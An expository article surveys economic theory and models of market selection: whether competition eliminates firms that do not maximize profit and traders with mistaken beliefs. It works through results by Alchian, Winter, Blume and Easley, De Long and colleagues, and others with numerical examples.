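# Limits of market selection: when non-maximizing firms and traders survive

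## Does competition weed out firms that do not maximize profit?

The market selection hypothesis is that competition shifts resources to those who behave optimally until the rest have a negligible effect on the market. Economists have used it mainly to defend the assumption, made in most models of markets, that firms maximize profit and investors hold correct beliefs. Many real firms and investors plainly don't fit this assumption. If the hypothesis is true, the assumption can be wrong about most firms today and still describe the long run, because firms that don't maximize profit will have shrunk to nothing.

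Economists began to formally model the argument that competition weeds out firms that do not maximize profit in the 1960s, and found that it holds under some conditions and fails under others. Their theorems first concerned firms and later traders as well. People make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that competition will favour companies that let AI systems decide and act without human approval. The theorems are not about AI, so how far they apply to this claim is a matter of inference.

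A maximizing firm picks the most profitable plan open to it. A firm vanishes if its share of capital, or its owner's consumption, tends to zero; otherwise it survives. Both terms describe the very long run, so a firm that is vanishing may still trade for decades. Selection changes the mix of firms, as some grow and others die, while each firm keeps behaving as before. It differs from adaptation, in which firms themselves change by imitation, learning or trial and error. The hypothesis that competition weeds out non-maximizers is attractive because selection alone is supposed to be enough, even if nobody in the market is clever.

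### The argument and an early reply

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Armen Alchian, 1950) argues that under uncertainty every action has a spread of possible outcomes, so a manager who aims to maximize profit still has to decide whether to prefer a high average with a wide spread or a lower average with a narrow one. Alchian proposed looking at results rather than motives, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their choices. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be without assuming that any traveller planned ahead.

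Alchian claimed only that a firm needs positive profits to survive, and that it earns them by being better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. He also gave luck a large part. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its players were even, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence that it has done anything right.

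Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay on the methodology of economics that firms might act out of habit, by chance or for any other reason, but those whose behaviour happens to match informed maximization will prosper and expand. The rest will lose resources and can survive only with outside money. He therefore treated survival as a reason to assume that firms maximize profit. *Competition and Selection* (Winter, 1987) describes the usual role of this argument as a "crutch" for standard theory.

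The economist Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that if economists believe in maximization because of selection, they should postulate the selection process itself rather than maximization, which selection implies only in certain circumstances. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, took this as a reason to split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that non-maximizing firms disappear. The second, which can be false even when the first is true, is that in the long run the economy then looks like the textbook equilibrium of one made up of maximizers.

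### Winter's conditions

Sidney Winter's Yale dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), put Friedman's argument into simple models of an industry. Winter later recalled, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), that the conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru describes these assumptions in *Innovation and Organization*.

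Selection takes time, so it works only if firms keep behaving in the same way. Winter therefore distinguished a firm's rule of action, such as a pricing or investment rule, from the action it takes on a given day. If firms chose their methods afresh each year, those that grew from this year's profit would behave differently next year, and capital would never accumulate in firms using any one method. Edith Penrose had raised this objection to Alchian's argument about random behaviour in 1952. It doesn't apply to Alchian's example of travellers only because each traveller picks a road once and stays on it.

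Selection also works only on the rules that firms already follow, so if no firm maximizes profit at the start, no maximizing firm can be selected (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). The best of the existing firms survive instead, which is all that Alchian had claimed.

For competition to weed out less profitable firms, more profitable firms must also grow. In Winter's model, firms with positive profits expand by reinvesting them, firms with losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. But if the most profitable firm in an industry pays out everything it earns, or its owner likes it at its present size, it will not take customers from its rivals, and less profitable firms can survive indefinitely. Non-maximizing firms can also make up most of an industry, however fast the older ones fail, if enough new ones keep entering.

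The condition that seems hardest to meet is that competition must test rules under the circumstances that will matter later. Winter's industry can reach an equilibrium in which every remaining firm breaks even, and some of those firms may be following poor rules that happen to give the right action at current prices. Suppose the most profitable output today is 100 tons. A firm that calculates this figure and a firm that has always made 100 tons earn the same return, so competition favors neither. If fuel prices then double and the best output falls to 80 tons, the habitual firm starts to lose money, but it will fail only if the new prices last long enough to exhaust its funds. An industry that has been stable for a long time may therefore be full of firms whose rules have never been tested under other conditions. Very rapid change also weakens selection, because no rule then operates under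 the same conditions for long.

When firms that have hit on a profitable action expand, they bid up the prices of their inputs, and at the new prices that action may no longer be the most profitable.

Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, combined selection with satisficing, which means keeping a rule as long as its results are good enough. Once every firm is satisfied, none looks for a better rule, and the industry can settle without ever trying the best one. An innovating remnant, a minority of firms that keeps trying new rules, would solve this problem by supplying the variety that selection needs. But the selection argument then depends partly on adaptation, and the claim that selection alone is enough has to be dropped.

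### When prices respond to who is growing

In a later work, a 1982 book, Richard Nelson and Winter did find that firms behave in the long run as if they maximized profit. Blume and Easley say this result depends on fixed prices and a technology open to all firms, which together ensure that one type of firm is always the fittest. Their own 2002 model lets prices change.

In the model, workers sell inputs and capitalists each own one firm. Inputs bought today become goods for sale tomorrow. There is no capital market, so a firm can buy inputs only with its retained earnings, the profit it has not paid out. Each owner decides how much to consume and how much to leave in the firm. This choice depends on the owner's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient owners, who give more weight to the future.

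Their main theorem compares any two owners, H and K. For each period, it multiplies each owner's discount factor by the return on an extra unit invested in that owner's firm, then divides K's result by H's. If the running product of these ratios tends to zero over time, so do K's share of capital and K's consumption. The owners' tastes in consumption have almost no effect on this result, and their firms need not be in the same industry.

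When the discount factors are equal, only returns matter, and Friedman was right in this case. Suppose H's firm maximizes profit and earns 5% a period while K's earns 4%. The running product of 1.04/1.05 is about 0.38 after 100 periods and below 0.01 after 500, so K slowly vanishes. Unequal patience can reverse the outcome. A maximizer that earns 7% for an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 has a score of 1.07 × 0.95, or about 1.017. A non-maximizer that earns 5% for an owner with a discount factor of 0.97 has a higher score, about 1.019, so the maximizer vanishes if those figures persist.

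The theorem uses realized returns, which depend on which firms remain in the market. If a firm is the only producer of a good that consumers need, its decline makes the good scarce. The price then rises without limit, and so does the firm's return. A rival whose owner is equally patient therefore cannot drive the firm out of the market, however badly it is managed.

Price movements are a stronger objection to the second part of the hypothesis. Blume and Easley construct an economy with one input and two consumer goods, x and y, in which all consumers are equally patient. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of x and 0.1 of y, firm 2 makes 0.05 of x and 1 of y, firm 3 makes 0.9 of x and 0.15 of y, and firm 4 makes 0.3 of x and 0.7 of y. Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient because a combination of firms 1 and 2 can make more of both goods from the same input. For example, if firm 1 gets about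 89% of a unit of input and firm 2 gets the rest, they make as much x as firm 3 would, and 0.19 of y instead of 0.15. In the textbook equilibrium, only firms 1 and 2 operate.

Whether the economy gets there depends on how readily consumers replace one good with the other, which is measured by a parameter of the utility function. At 1 the goods are perfect substitutes, and at large negative values consumers want them in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Blume and Easley simulated the growth of the four firms' capital for a range of values of this parameter.

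| Utility parameter | Firms left in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 to −1.71 | 1 and 2, in the efficient proportions |
| −1.71 to −1.778 | 1 and 2, in a cycle that never settles |
| −1.778 to −5.243 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| −5.243 to −6.284 | 1 and 4 |
| −6.284 to −7.64 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| below −7.64 | 3 and 4 |

When firm 1 has too much capital, it makes too much x. Consumers have little use for x without y, so the price of x collapses. Firm 1 takes a heavy loss while firm 2 gains, and in the next period firm 2 makes too much y. These swings die down over time unless x and y are strong complements, in which case they continue forever.

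Swings in returns slow the growth of a firm that funds itself from its own earnings. Capital that shrinks by half and then grows by half ends at 75% of where it began, while capital that shrinks by 5% twice ends at about 90%. Firms 3 and 4 produce more balanced mixes than the two specialists, so a glut of either good hurts them less, which probably explains why they last. Blume and Easley themselves attribute their survival to the market's failure to coordinate firms 1 and 2. If those two merged and one owner divided the capital between them, firms 3 and 4 would vanish.

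An efficient newcomer does no better. Blume and Easley simulate an economy that initially contains only firms 3 and 4, with goods that are very strong complements, and in which an entrepreneur then discovers firm 1's technology. The entrant loses its capital even when it starts with a third of the total.

This constructed example shows what can happen, but not how often it does, and its parameter values are extreme. At −7.64, a 10% change in relative prices changes the proportions in which people buy the two goods by only a little over 1%. The example is also consistent with the theorem that selection favours the most profitable among firms that share a technology. But it shows that an efficient economy does not follow from that result, and anyone who wants to use the hypothesis as Friedman did needs that inference.

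### Why capital markets do not settle the matter

Friedman also expected investors to refuse to fund badly run firms. Blume and Easley add loans and outside investment to their model to test whether this makes the selection hypothesis hold. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund a non-maximizing firm. No selection takes place, because money is allocated correctly from the start.

Selection can begin only when some investors are wrong, and it then acts on investors rather than directly on firms. A badly run firm lasts as long as the investors who believe in it still have money. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a mistaken investor always puts 12.5% of savings into an inferior technology, while a second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. The second investor takes over the market only if they start with more than about 99.94% of the wealth.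 Their forecasts are wrong as long as the mistaken investor has any weight in the market.

In the paper's examples, investors who can also foresee the effects of other people's mistakes do win, but Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that anyone is so well informed. The question about firms has now become one about traders and their beliefs, and the answer depends on whether markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible future event.

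### Chance and market power

The 2002 model has no randomness, but Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms whose earnings fluctuate randomly and reached a conclusion opposite to Friedman's. Each firm starts with a stock of capital. Earnings can raise or lower the stock, dividends to the owners lower it, and the firm goes bankrupt if it reaches zero. Maximizing profit here means maximizing the expected sum of discounted dividends, which is what the firm is worth to investors who are indifferent to risk.

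Each extra dollar a profit-maximizing firm keeps in the business earns less than the one before, so above some level of capital a dollar is worth more to the owners if it is paid out. Below that level the firm pays out nothing, and above it the firm pays out the excess as fast as it can. Its reserves therefore never exceed a fixed ceiling. There is always some chance of a run of losses long enough to exhaust those reserves, and over unlimited time such a run is bound to occur. Dutta and Radner prove that the maximizing firm fails in finite time with probability one.

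A firm that pays its owners a steady amount below its average earnings can build up reserves without limit and has a positive chance of surviving forever. If a firm starts with capital of 50, earns an average of 10 a year with a standard deviation of 10, and pays out 8 a year, its chance of never failing is about 86%, according to the standard formula for a random walk with upward drift.

Investors would be better off with the maximizer, but Dutta and Radner argue that they also fund other firms because firms differ in what they could earn. When the market rate of return is below the best return a firm could offer, its founder can depart from maximization and still pay investors that rate. If founders are varied enough, some firms of the kinds that can last get funded, and after a long time practically all surviving firms are non-maximizers, even with new firms arriving in every period.

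The result depends heavily on the assumption that bankruptcy is final, which Dutta and Radner justify informally by the cost of refinancing. If investors could cheaply rescue a sound firm after a bad run, thin reserves would matter much less. The theorem also sets no date for failure, so failure in finite time could still take centuries. The same mechanism appears in a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt. According to Tokumaru, the maximizing firms earned the most but were less viable than firms with simpler adaptive rules, because they ran so close to the ideal scale that they had no margin when demand shifted.

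A maximizer can lose because of a rival's strategy as well as by chance. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms with market power, meaning firms large enough to affect their rivals' profits. Suppose two firms each earn 10, and one raises its output so much that its own profit falls to 8 and its rival's to 5. The firm that raised output is no longer maximizing profit and has lowered its own chance of survival, but it has lowered its rival's chance by more. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful". The argument follows from Alchian's remark that success is relative. It depends on firm size, because in a market of many small firms the extra output would barely move the price, and the firm that produced it would bear nearly all of the cost.

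## Can traders with mistaken beliefs outlast rational ones?

Friedman also argued that selection removes speculators who push prices away from an asset's true value, because they must on average buy high and sell low and so lose their money. Noise traders act on mistaken beliefs, for example that a stockbroker's tip or a pattern in a price chart contains useful information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which noise traders can earn more on average than rational investors, who hold correct beliefs and bet against the noise traders.

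### How noise traders can earn more

The model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, in every period. People can turn the safe asset into goods and back at will, so its price is always 1. The supply of the other asset is fixed, so its price can move, but it would also sell for 1 if everyone were rational.

Investors live for two periods. They buy assets when young, then sell them to the next generation when old and spend everything. A fraction μ of investors are noise traders, who misjudge the second asset's future price by an amount that varies randomly across generations. On average they overestimate it by ρ*, and the variance of their error is σ². Rational investors know exactly how wrong the noise traders are today, but not what the next generation of noise traders will believe. If they buy the asset because it looks cheap, they may have to sell it when noise traders are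 even more pessimistic. The asset is risky only because of noise traders, but this risk makes rational investors bet against them cautiously, so the wrong price persists.

The result depends on investors having short horizons. Investors who could wait for opinion to recover would face less risk, and De Long and colleagues accept that prices would then move closer to true values. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that clients judge money managers often.

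Closed-end funds are a fairly close real-world match for the two assets. Such a fund holds a portfolio of shares and passes on the dividends, yet its own shares often sell for much less than the portfolio is worth. The discount narrows when a fund announces that it will liquidate or let investors redeem their shares. The model would predict this, because the fund's holders then no longer depend on what others will think of it. This is evidence that changing opinions create risk, but not that noise traders profit from it.

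Both groups earn r on the safe asset. The difference in their returns is therefore the extra amount of the risky asset that noise traders hold, multiplied by that asset's excess return over the safe one. Let V be the variance of next period's price and γ a measure of how much investors dislike risk. Noise traders who overestimate the price by ρ hold ρ/(2γV) more of the risky asset than rational investors do. Its expected excess return is 2γV − μρ, where the first term is compensation for risk and the second is the return lost because noise traders have bid up the price. V equals μ²σ²/(1 + r)², so multiplying the two expressions and averaging over ρ gives the noise traders' expected advantage:

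ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²) / (2γμσ²)

De Long and colleagues identify four effects in this formula. The first ρ* is the "hold more" effect, in which bullish noise traders own more of the risky asset and so earn more of the reward for bearing risk. The ρ*² term is price pressure, because their buying raises the price and lowers the return. The σ² in the numerator is bad timing, since noise traders buy most when other noise traders are also buying. The denominator is the "create space" effect, in which more erratic opinions among noise traders make rational investors less willing to bet against them. The σ² in the denominator cancels the σ² in the bad-timing term, so more erratic opinions reduce the loss from price pressure but not the loss from bad timing.

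For example, suppose half of investors are noise traders, σ² is 0.01, and the other values make (1 + r)²/(2γμσ²) equal 2.

| Average overestimate (ρ*) | Noise traders' expected advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | +0.06 |
| 0.25 | +0.105 |
| 0.40 | +0.06 |
| 0.50 | −0.02 |

Noise traders who are right on average earn less than rational investors because they time their trades badly. Pessimists do even worse because they also hold less of the risky asset, which has the higher expected return. Very bullish noise traders bid up that asset's price so far that the extra return disappears. In this example, noise traders earn more than rational investors only if their average bullishness, ρ*, lies between about 0.02 and 0.48.

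For some parameter values, no degree of optimism gives traders an advantage. The formula can be positive only if γ times the standard deviation of the price exceeds 1 + r. If r is 5% and the standard deviation is 0.2, this requires an investor with wealth of 1 to have a relative risk aversion above 10. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly people avoid gambles with a share of their wealth, and economists usually assume values between 1 and 10. In a version of the model where 90% of each period's error carries over to the next, the required figure falls to about 3.4, which is well within that range.

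Even when noise traders earn higher returns, they have lower expected utility than rational investors because they bear more risk. De Long and colleagues also warn that higher expected returns do not prove that noise traders survive. Selection would still work against them if they had a small chance of great wealth but were almost certain to be poor. Their model cannot show whether this happens, because it fixes the number of noise traders and nobody in it lives long enough to accumulate wealth.

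### Copying successful investors

De Long and colleagues therefore let new investors choose whom to copy. Under their first rule, a few members of each generation switch to whichever strategy earned the higher return in the last period. With certain dividends, the outcome depends on the initial share of noise traders. When there are few noise traders, they create little risk, so rational investors bet heavily against them and the noise traders' share tends to fall. If their initial share is above a threshold, it tends to grow until they dominate. In the example above, with ρ* at 0.25, the threshold is 29% of investors.

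If dividends are uncertain too, noise traders who are bullish on average never disappear. A few of them cannot hold the whole supply of the risky asset, so rational investors must own some of it, and they will do so only if it pays a premium. The noise traders hold more of the asset, so they earn more of the premium. De Long and colleagues prove that the noise traders' expected long-run share stays above some positive level as switching becomes very slow.

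Under the second rule, new investors copy the strategy that gave the higher realized utility. Bad returns then drive away more followers than good returns attract, and the noise traders' share falls towards zero. De Long and colleagues prefer the first rule because investors often see a reward for taking risk as evidence of skill. This mistake seems plausible for people choosing a fund from its recent record. But both rules involve adaptation, so neither tests whether selection alone would remove noise traders.

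Besides the imitation rule, market size and the kind of mistaken belief also affect which traders survive. Palomino (1994), in *Noise Trading in Small Markets*, finds that noise traders can survive under some imitation rules when markets are small enough for individual trades to move prices. Hirshleifer and Luo (2000), in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, study traders who have real information but think it more precise than it is. These traders act on it more aggressively than rational traders do, and so profit more from the mispricing that a third group of traders creates. When people copy profitable strategies, some overconfident traders always remain.

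In their model, how many overconfident traders survive depends heavily on the size of their mistake. Suppose the variance of the error in the traders' information is 1, risk aversion is 0.5, and the variances of the asset's payoff and of the third group's trades are both 1. If overconfident traders believe the error variance is 0.2, they end up as 6% of the informed traders. If they believe it is 0.5, they end up as 25%, and if they believe it is 0.8, they drive out the rational traders. The informed traders profit at the expense of the third group, whose losses never reduce its trading. A full account of selection would have to explain why that group survives.

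### Average growth and typical growth

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models how much wealth noise traders accumulate. They underestimate how variable returns are, so they hold more of a risky asset with a higher expected return. Their trades do not affect prices. Although they take too much risk and consume more than rational investors, as a group they eventually hold a high share of total wealth with probability close to one.

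Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet pays double. In each round, every trader divides all their wealth between heads and tails. One trader bets 60% on heads and 40% on tails, which multiplies their wealth by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. Another wrongly believes that heads comes up 90% of the time, and bets 90% on heads and 10% on tails.

| Stakes (heads/tails) | Expected growth per round | Log growth rate | Wealth after 6 heads and 4 tails, starting from 1 |
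|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 4% | +0.020 | 1.22 |
| 90/10 | 16% | −0.291 | 0.05 |

A trader's wealth in the long run depends on the log growth rate, which is the average of the logarithm of the growth factor, because gains and losses multiply. One head and one tail leave the 90/10 trader with 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of the original stake. After 100 rounds, rare and very long runs of luck raise this trader's expected wealth to about 2.8 million times the original stake, but with the typical 60 heads and 40 tails almost nothing is left.

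De Long and colleagues accept that any single noise trader's share of wealth eventually falls, but they argue that bad luck specific to one trader averages out across a group. Suppose a million 90/10 traders each bet on a separate coin. After one round, about 600,000 have 1.8 and the rest have 0.2, so the group's total wealth has grown by almost exactly 16%. The total wealth of a million 60/40 traders has grown by 4%.

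Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, use a model of this kind to reply that the conclusion depends on whether the number of traders or time goes to infinity first. If the number of traders does, there are always enough lucky noise traders to keep the group growing by 16% a round, and its share of wealth tends to one. If the number of traders is fixed, however large, and time goes to infinity, every noise trader's share tends to zero, and so does the group's. Blume and Easley regard the second calculation as the right one because real economies contain finitely many traders.

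This reply seems correct for the long run, but it does not specify how long that is. One can infer from the same arithmetic that a reckless group can gain share for quite some time if it has many members whose luck is independent. A rough calculation suggests that a thousand 90/10 traders would, as a group, stay ahead of a thousand 60/40 traders for about 50 rounds. With a million of each, the lead would last for about 130 rounds, but by then it would depend on a few extraordinarily lucky traders. If all the traders bet on the same coin, their luck does not average out, and the 90/10 group shrinks as fast as any one of its members. Noise traders who follow the same fashion are closer to this case.

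Optimism can also make a mistaken trader's wealth grow faster by offsetting their caution, regardless of group size. The 60/40 stakes give the highest possible log growth rate, but a rational trader chooses them only if their relative risk aversion is 1. A rational trader with a relative risk aversion of 3 stakes about 53/47, and their log growth rate is only +0.011. An equally cautious trader who wrongly believes that heads comes up 80% of the time stakes about 61/39 and achieves +0.020. In Blume and Easley's version of the game, however, traders also decide how much to spend, and the optimist saves about 4% less of their wealth in each round than the rational trader, which more than cancels the gain.

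### Survival and influence on prices

The 1991 model takes prices as given. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004; final version 2006) works out prices and wealth together. Two traders each start with half of a stock, which pays one dividend at a distant final date, and they consume nothing before then. One has correct beliefs, while the other always misjudges the dividend's growth rate and never learns.

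If relative risk aversion is 1, the mistaken trader always vanishes. If it is higher, a moderate optimist drives out the rational trader, while pessimists and strong optimists vanish. Optimism is moderate if the trader overestimates dividend growth by less than 2(γ − 1) times its variance, where γ is now relative risk aversion. With γ equal to 3 and a standard deviation of 15% a year, a trader can overestimate annual growth by up to 9 percentage points and still drive out the rational trader. Optimism offsets caution, as in the coin game, even though the optimist's trades move prices here. Blume and Easley trace such results to the assumption that the economy can grow without limit. It also matters that traders spend nothing along the way, as the coin game suggests.

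Kogan and colleagues' main finding is that survival and influence on prices are separate. In their one-period example, a stock is worth half as much as a safe bond until a noise trader with very little wealth buys claims to most of the dividend in the worst outcomes, where the dividend is close to zero. Everyone else would be nearly destitute in those outcomes, so they would pay a great deal for slightly more. The stock's price falls by about half, however small the noise trader's wealth.

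Mistaken traders can keep affecting prices long after they have lost nearly all their wealth. Kogan and colleagues simulate a pessimist in an economy with a horizon of 400 years. After 150 years the rational trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth, yet the stock's expected return per unit of risk is still close to 0.45 in most cases, compared with 0.15 without the pessimist. For these parameter values, the pessimist's influence lasts for roughly half the horizon before it fades. Friedman's argument about speculators therefore requires both that mistaken traders lose their wealth and that prices then recover quickly, and the second can fail even when the first holds.

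This also undermines part of the 1991 argument, which assumed that noise traders with negligible wealth do not affect prices. Kogan and colleagues point out that these traders' effect on prices can change how they invest and make it harder for them to recover from losses.

### A stable mix of rational and other traders

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a market of disciplined traders and undisciplined ones, who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. It uses replicator dynamics, a standard equation from evolutionary game theory in which a type's share grows when it does better than average. Disciplined traders do better when there are many undisciplined traders to exploit, while undisciplined traders do better when there are many disciplined ones to keep prices accurate and make it easy to trade. Each type therefore has an advantage when it is rare,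 and if their costs are not too different, the market settles at a fixed mix. In Zhang's numerical example, 37.5% of traders end up disciplined, whatever the starting point.

Zhang treats algorithmic and AI trading as a fall in the cost of disciplined trading. In the example, removing that cost raises the share of disciplined traders only to 62.5%. But if many traders use similar data and models, the two types may harm each other. The mix then becomes a tipping point, and the market moves to one type or the other depending on which side of that point it started.

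Zhang assumes rather than derives the benefits the two types give each other. The model contains no prices, and Zhang does not test it on data. If disciplined traders mainly take money from the others, as Friedman supposed, the stable mix can disappear. Blume and Easley had objected in 2008 to adding replicator dynamics to market models by default. They suspected that economists often choose the equation because it is familiar, when a model of imitation should reflect how traders learn from one another.

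The objection has less force if the shares in Zhang's model are shares of capital, because reinvested capital grows in proportion to its return even if no one copies anyone else. But in that case, when returns are random, a type's success has to be measured by its log growth rate. A model that used average returns instead would favour the 90/10 trader in the coin game.

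## When do markets reward accurate beliefs?

The mistaken traders in the models above often do well because rational traders cannot bet against them freely, or because nobody has to decide how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study markets where traders can bet freely and must choose how much to save. They prove that if markets are complete, the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and all traders have the same discount factor, then traders with correct beliefs drive out those whose beliefs stay wrong, regardless of their attitudes to risk.

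Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, had already proved this for an economy in which all income comes from a fixed set of dividend-paying assets. Sandroni started from Blume and Easley's 1992 result that, when all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the one with the highest log growth rate ends up with everything. That trader need not have the most accurate beliefs, as with the cautious optimist in the coin game. In the later theorems, traders choose how much to save, and accuracy then determines the outcome. Blume and Easley extended Sandroni's result to any efficient allocation of bounded resources.

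### How the proof works

Suppose a coin has the same probability of heads in every period, traders can bet on every flip, and each trader has a fixed belief about the probability. Complete markets lead to an efficient allocation, in which no two traders could both gain by exchanging consumption after one sequence of flips for consumption after another. For traders 1 and 2, this implies

u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = k × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (p₁/p₂)

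Here u′(c) is marginal utility, the value to a trader of slightly more consumption, and β is the discount factor. The p terms are the probabilities that the two traders assigned in advance to the sequence of t flips that occurred, and k is a constant that depends on the traders' initial wealth. If trader 2 thought this sequence unlikely, they sold much of their claim on it to trader 1, so trader 2 now consumes little and has high marginal utility.

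Taking logarithms turns the products into sums with one term per flip. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value. In the long run, the logarithm of the ratio therefore changes by s₁ − s₂ per period, where s is a trader's survival index:

s = log β − relative entropy

Relative entropy measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. If the true probability of heads is ρ and the trader believes it is q, the relative entropy is ρ log(ρ/q) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − q)), which is zero only if q equals ρ.

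If s₁ is larger than s₂, the ratio of trader 2's marginal utility to trader 1's grows without limit. Trader 1's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because nobody can consume more than the economy's bounded total resources. Trader 2's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if their consumption tends to zero.

The proof assumes almost nothing about the traders' utility functions except that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Risk aversion does affect how long selection takes. The logarithm of the traders' consumption ratio changes a third as fast if both have a relative risk aversion of 3 as it does if both have a relative risk aversion of 1.

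### Patience can outweigh accuracy

If discount factors differ, a patient trader with wrong beliefs can have a higher survival index than a less patient trader with more accurate beliefs. In this example, the true probability of heads is 0.6.

| | Belief | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
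| Trader 2 | 0.7 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.023 | −0.043 |

Trader 1 vanishes even though their belief is exactly right. With a relative risk aversion of 1, trader 1 spends 5% of their wealth in each period and trader 2 spends only 2%. Trader 2's bad bets cost them about 2.3% a period relative to trader 1, but they gain more than that by spending less. Trader 1 would vanish as long as trader 2's discount factor was above about 0.972.

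If total resources are constant, the price of a claim that pays 1 after heads, relative to a certain payment of 1, settles at 0.7 and stays wrong forever, even though someone who knew the truth was in the market from the start. Trader 1 preferred to consume early and did so, which was not a mistake. The impatient owner of a profitable firm did the same in Blume and Easley's 2002 model.

If the two traders are equally patient, trader 1 wins, and the logarithm of trader 1's wealth relative to trader 2's grows by about 0.023 per period. Trader 1 is typically 100 times as rich as trader 2 after about 200 periods. But luck changes the log ratio by about 0.22 per flip, so it matters more than accuracy for roughly the first 90 periods. When the error is smaller, luck matters more than accuracy for much longer. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture with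 worked code, considers a trader who overestimates the economy's growth by a tenth of its standard deviation. If this trader starts with the same wealth as an equally patient rival who has correct beliefs, the trader has a 24% chance of being ahead after 200 periods and about a 1% chance after 2,000.

### Selection and the accuracy of prices

When traders have a relative risk aversion of 1 and equal discount factors, the price of the claim on heads is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. Blume and Easley point out that each flip changes wealth shares exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of competing hypotheses. The market price is therefore the forecast of someone who initially gives each trader's belief a probability equal to that trader's initial wealth share, then updates by Bayes' rule.

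A Bayesian who never considers the true hypothesis ends up with the closest of the hypotheses he does consider, and a market similarly ends up with the closest of its traders' beliefs. This can make prices less accurate. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6 and two equally rich traders believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. The initial price is 0.6, which is correct because their errors cancel out. The relative entropy of the first belief is 0.020 and that of the second is 0.023, so the first trader eventually takes over and the price moves to 0.5. The difference is so small that luck would affect the traders' relative wealth more than accuracy would for almost 30,000 periods, while the price swung between the two beliefs.

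Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish the balancing of traders' opposite errors from selection among their beliefs. Selection ends the balancing because it leaves only the most accurate trader. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends their model by letting some traders' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus, and gives conditions under which the market still benefits from opposite errors.

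Prices may also never settle. If trader 2's discount factor were just high enough to equalize the two survival indices, the logarithm of the wealth ratio would be a random walk with no trend. Each trader would hold nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others, so the price would keep moving between 0.6 and 0.7. With four or more possible outcomes, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish. This happens if their beliefs lie between those of the other tied traders, because at any time some rival's more extreme bets have recently paid off. Exact ties are unlikely unless traders have the same beliefs and patience, but near ties would look similar for a long time.

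### Traders who learn

Real traders revise their beliefs. A Bayesian whose set of possible models includes the truth will normally learn it, but can still vanish if a rival learns faster. For example, suppose two equally patient Bayesians trade in a market where a commodity's price rises, falls or stays the same each day, with fixed probabilities. Trader A already knows how often the price stays the same, and has to estimate only how the remaining days divide between rises and falls. Trader B has to estimate both how often the price stays the same and how the remaining days divide.

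Both traders' estimates converge to the truth, but B makes larger errors along the way. After t periods, a Bayesian who estimates d parameters loses about d/(2t) per period in log wealth relative to someone who knows the truth. These losses add up to about (d/2) log t, which grows without limit, so B falls behind A by about half of log t and eventually vanishes. This selection against slow learners is extremely weak. Between periods 100 and 10,000, B's wealth relative to A's typically falls by a factor of 10, while an equally patient trader who always believed 0.7 in the coin example would fall behind by a factor of about 10⁹⁷.

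In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare Bayesians with no-regret learners, a family of algorithms from computer science that assume nothing about how outcomes arise. Regret is how far a trader's log wealth falls short of what the best fixed division of bets, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. They prove that a trader survives only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

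The regret of good no-regret algorithms grows like log t, so their average regret per period tends to zero, which computer scientists usually count as success. But a Bayesian who chooses from a finite list of models that includes the truth has constant expected regret, and so drives these algorithms out of the market.

The Bayesian can easily lose this advantage. If the true model is missing from the list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner drives them out, however small the error in the nearest model. The same happens if the Bayesian makes tiny random mistakes in weighing new data against old beliefs. A single change in the true probabilities can also greatly increase the Bayesian's regret, because by then the Bayesian may have nearly ruled out the model that has become correct. Easley and colleagues propose a modified rule that never lets the weight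 on any model get too small. Its regret stays constant if the probabilities never change, and grows only logarithmically with time if they do.

These results are also about the very long run. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6, one trader is certain that it is 0.61, and another starts with no idea and estimates it from the coin flips. A rough calculation suggests that the first trader would on average stay ahead for about 20,000 periods. Easley and colleagues also assume that no trader is large enough to move prices, which may not be true of the biggest automated traders.

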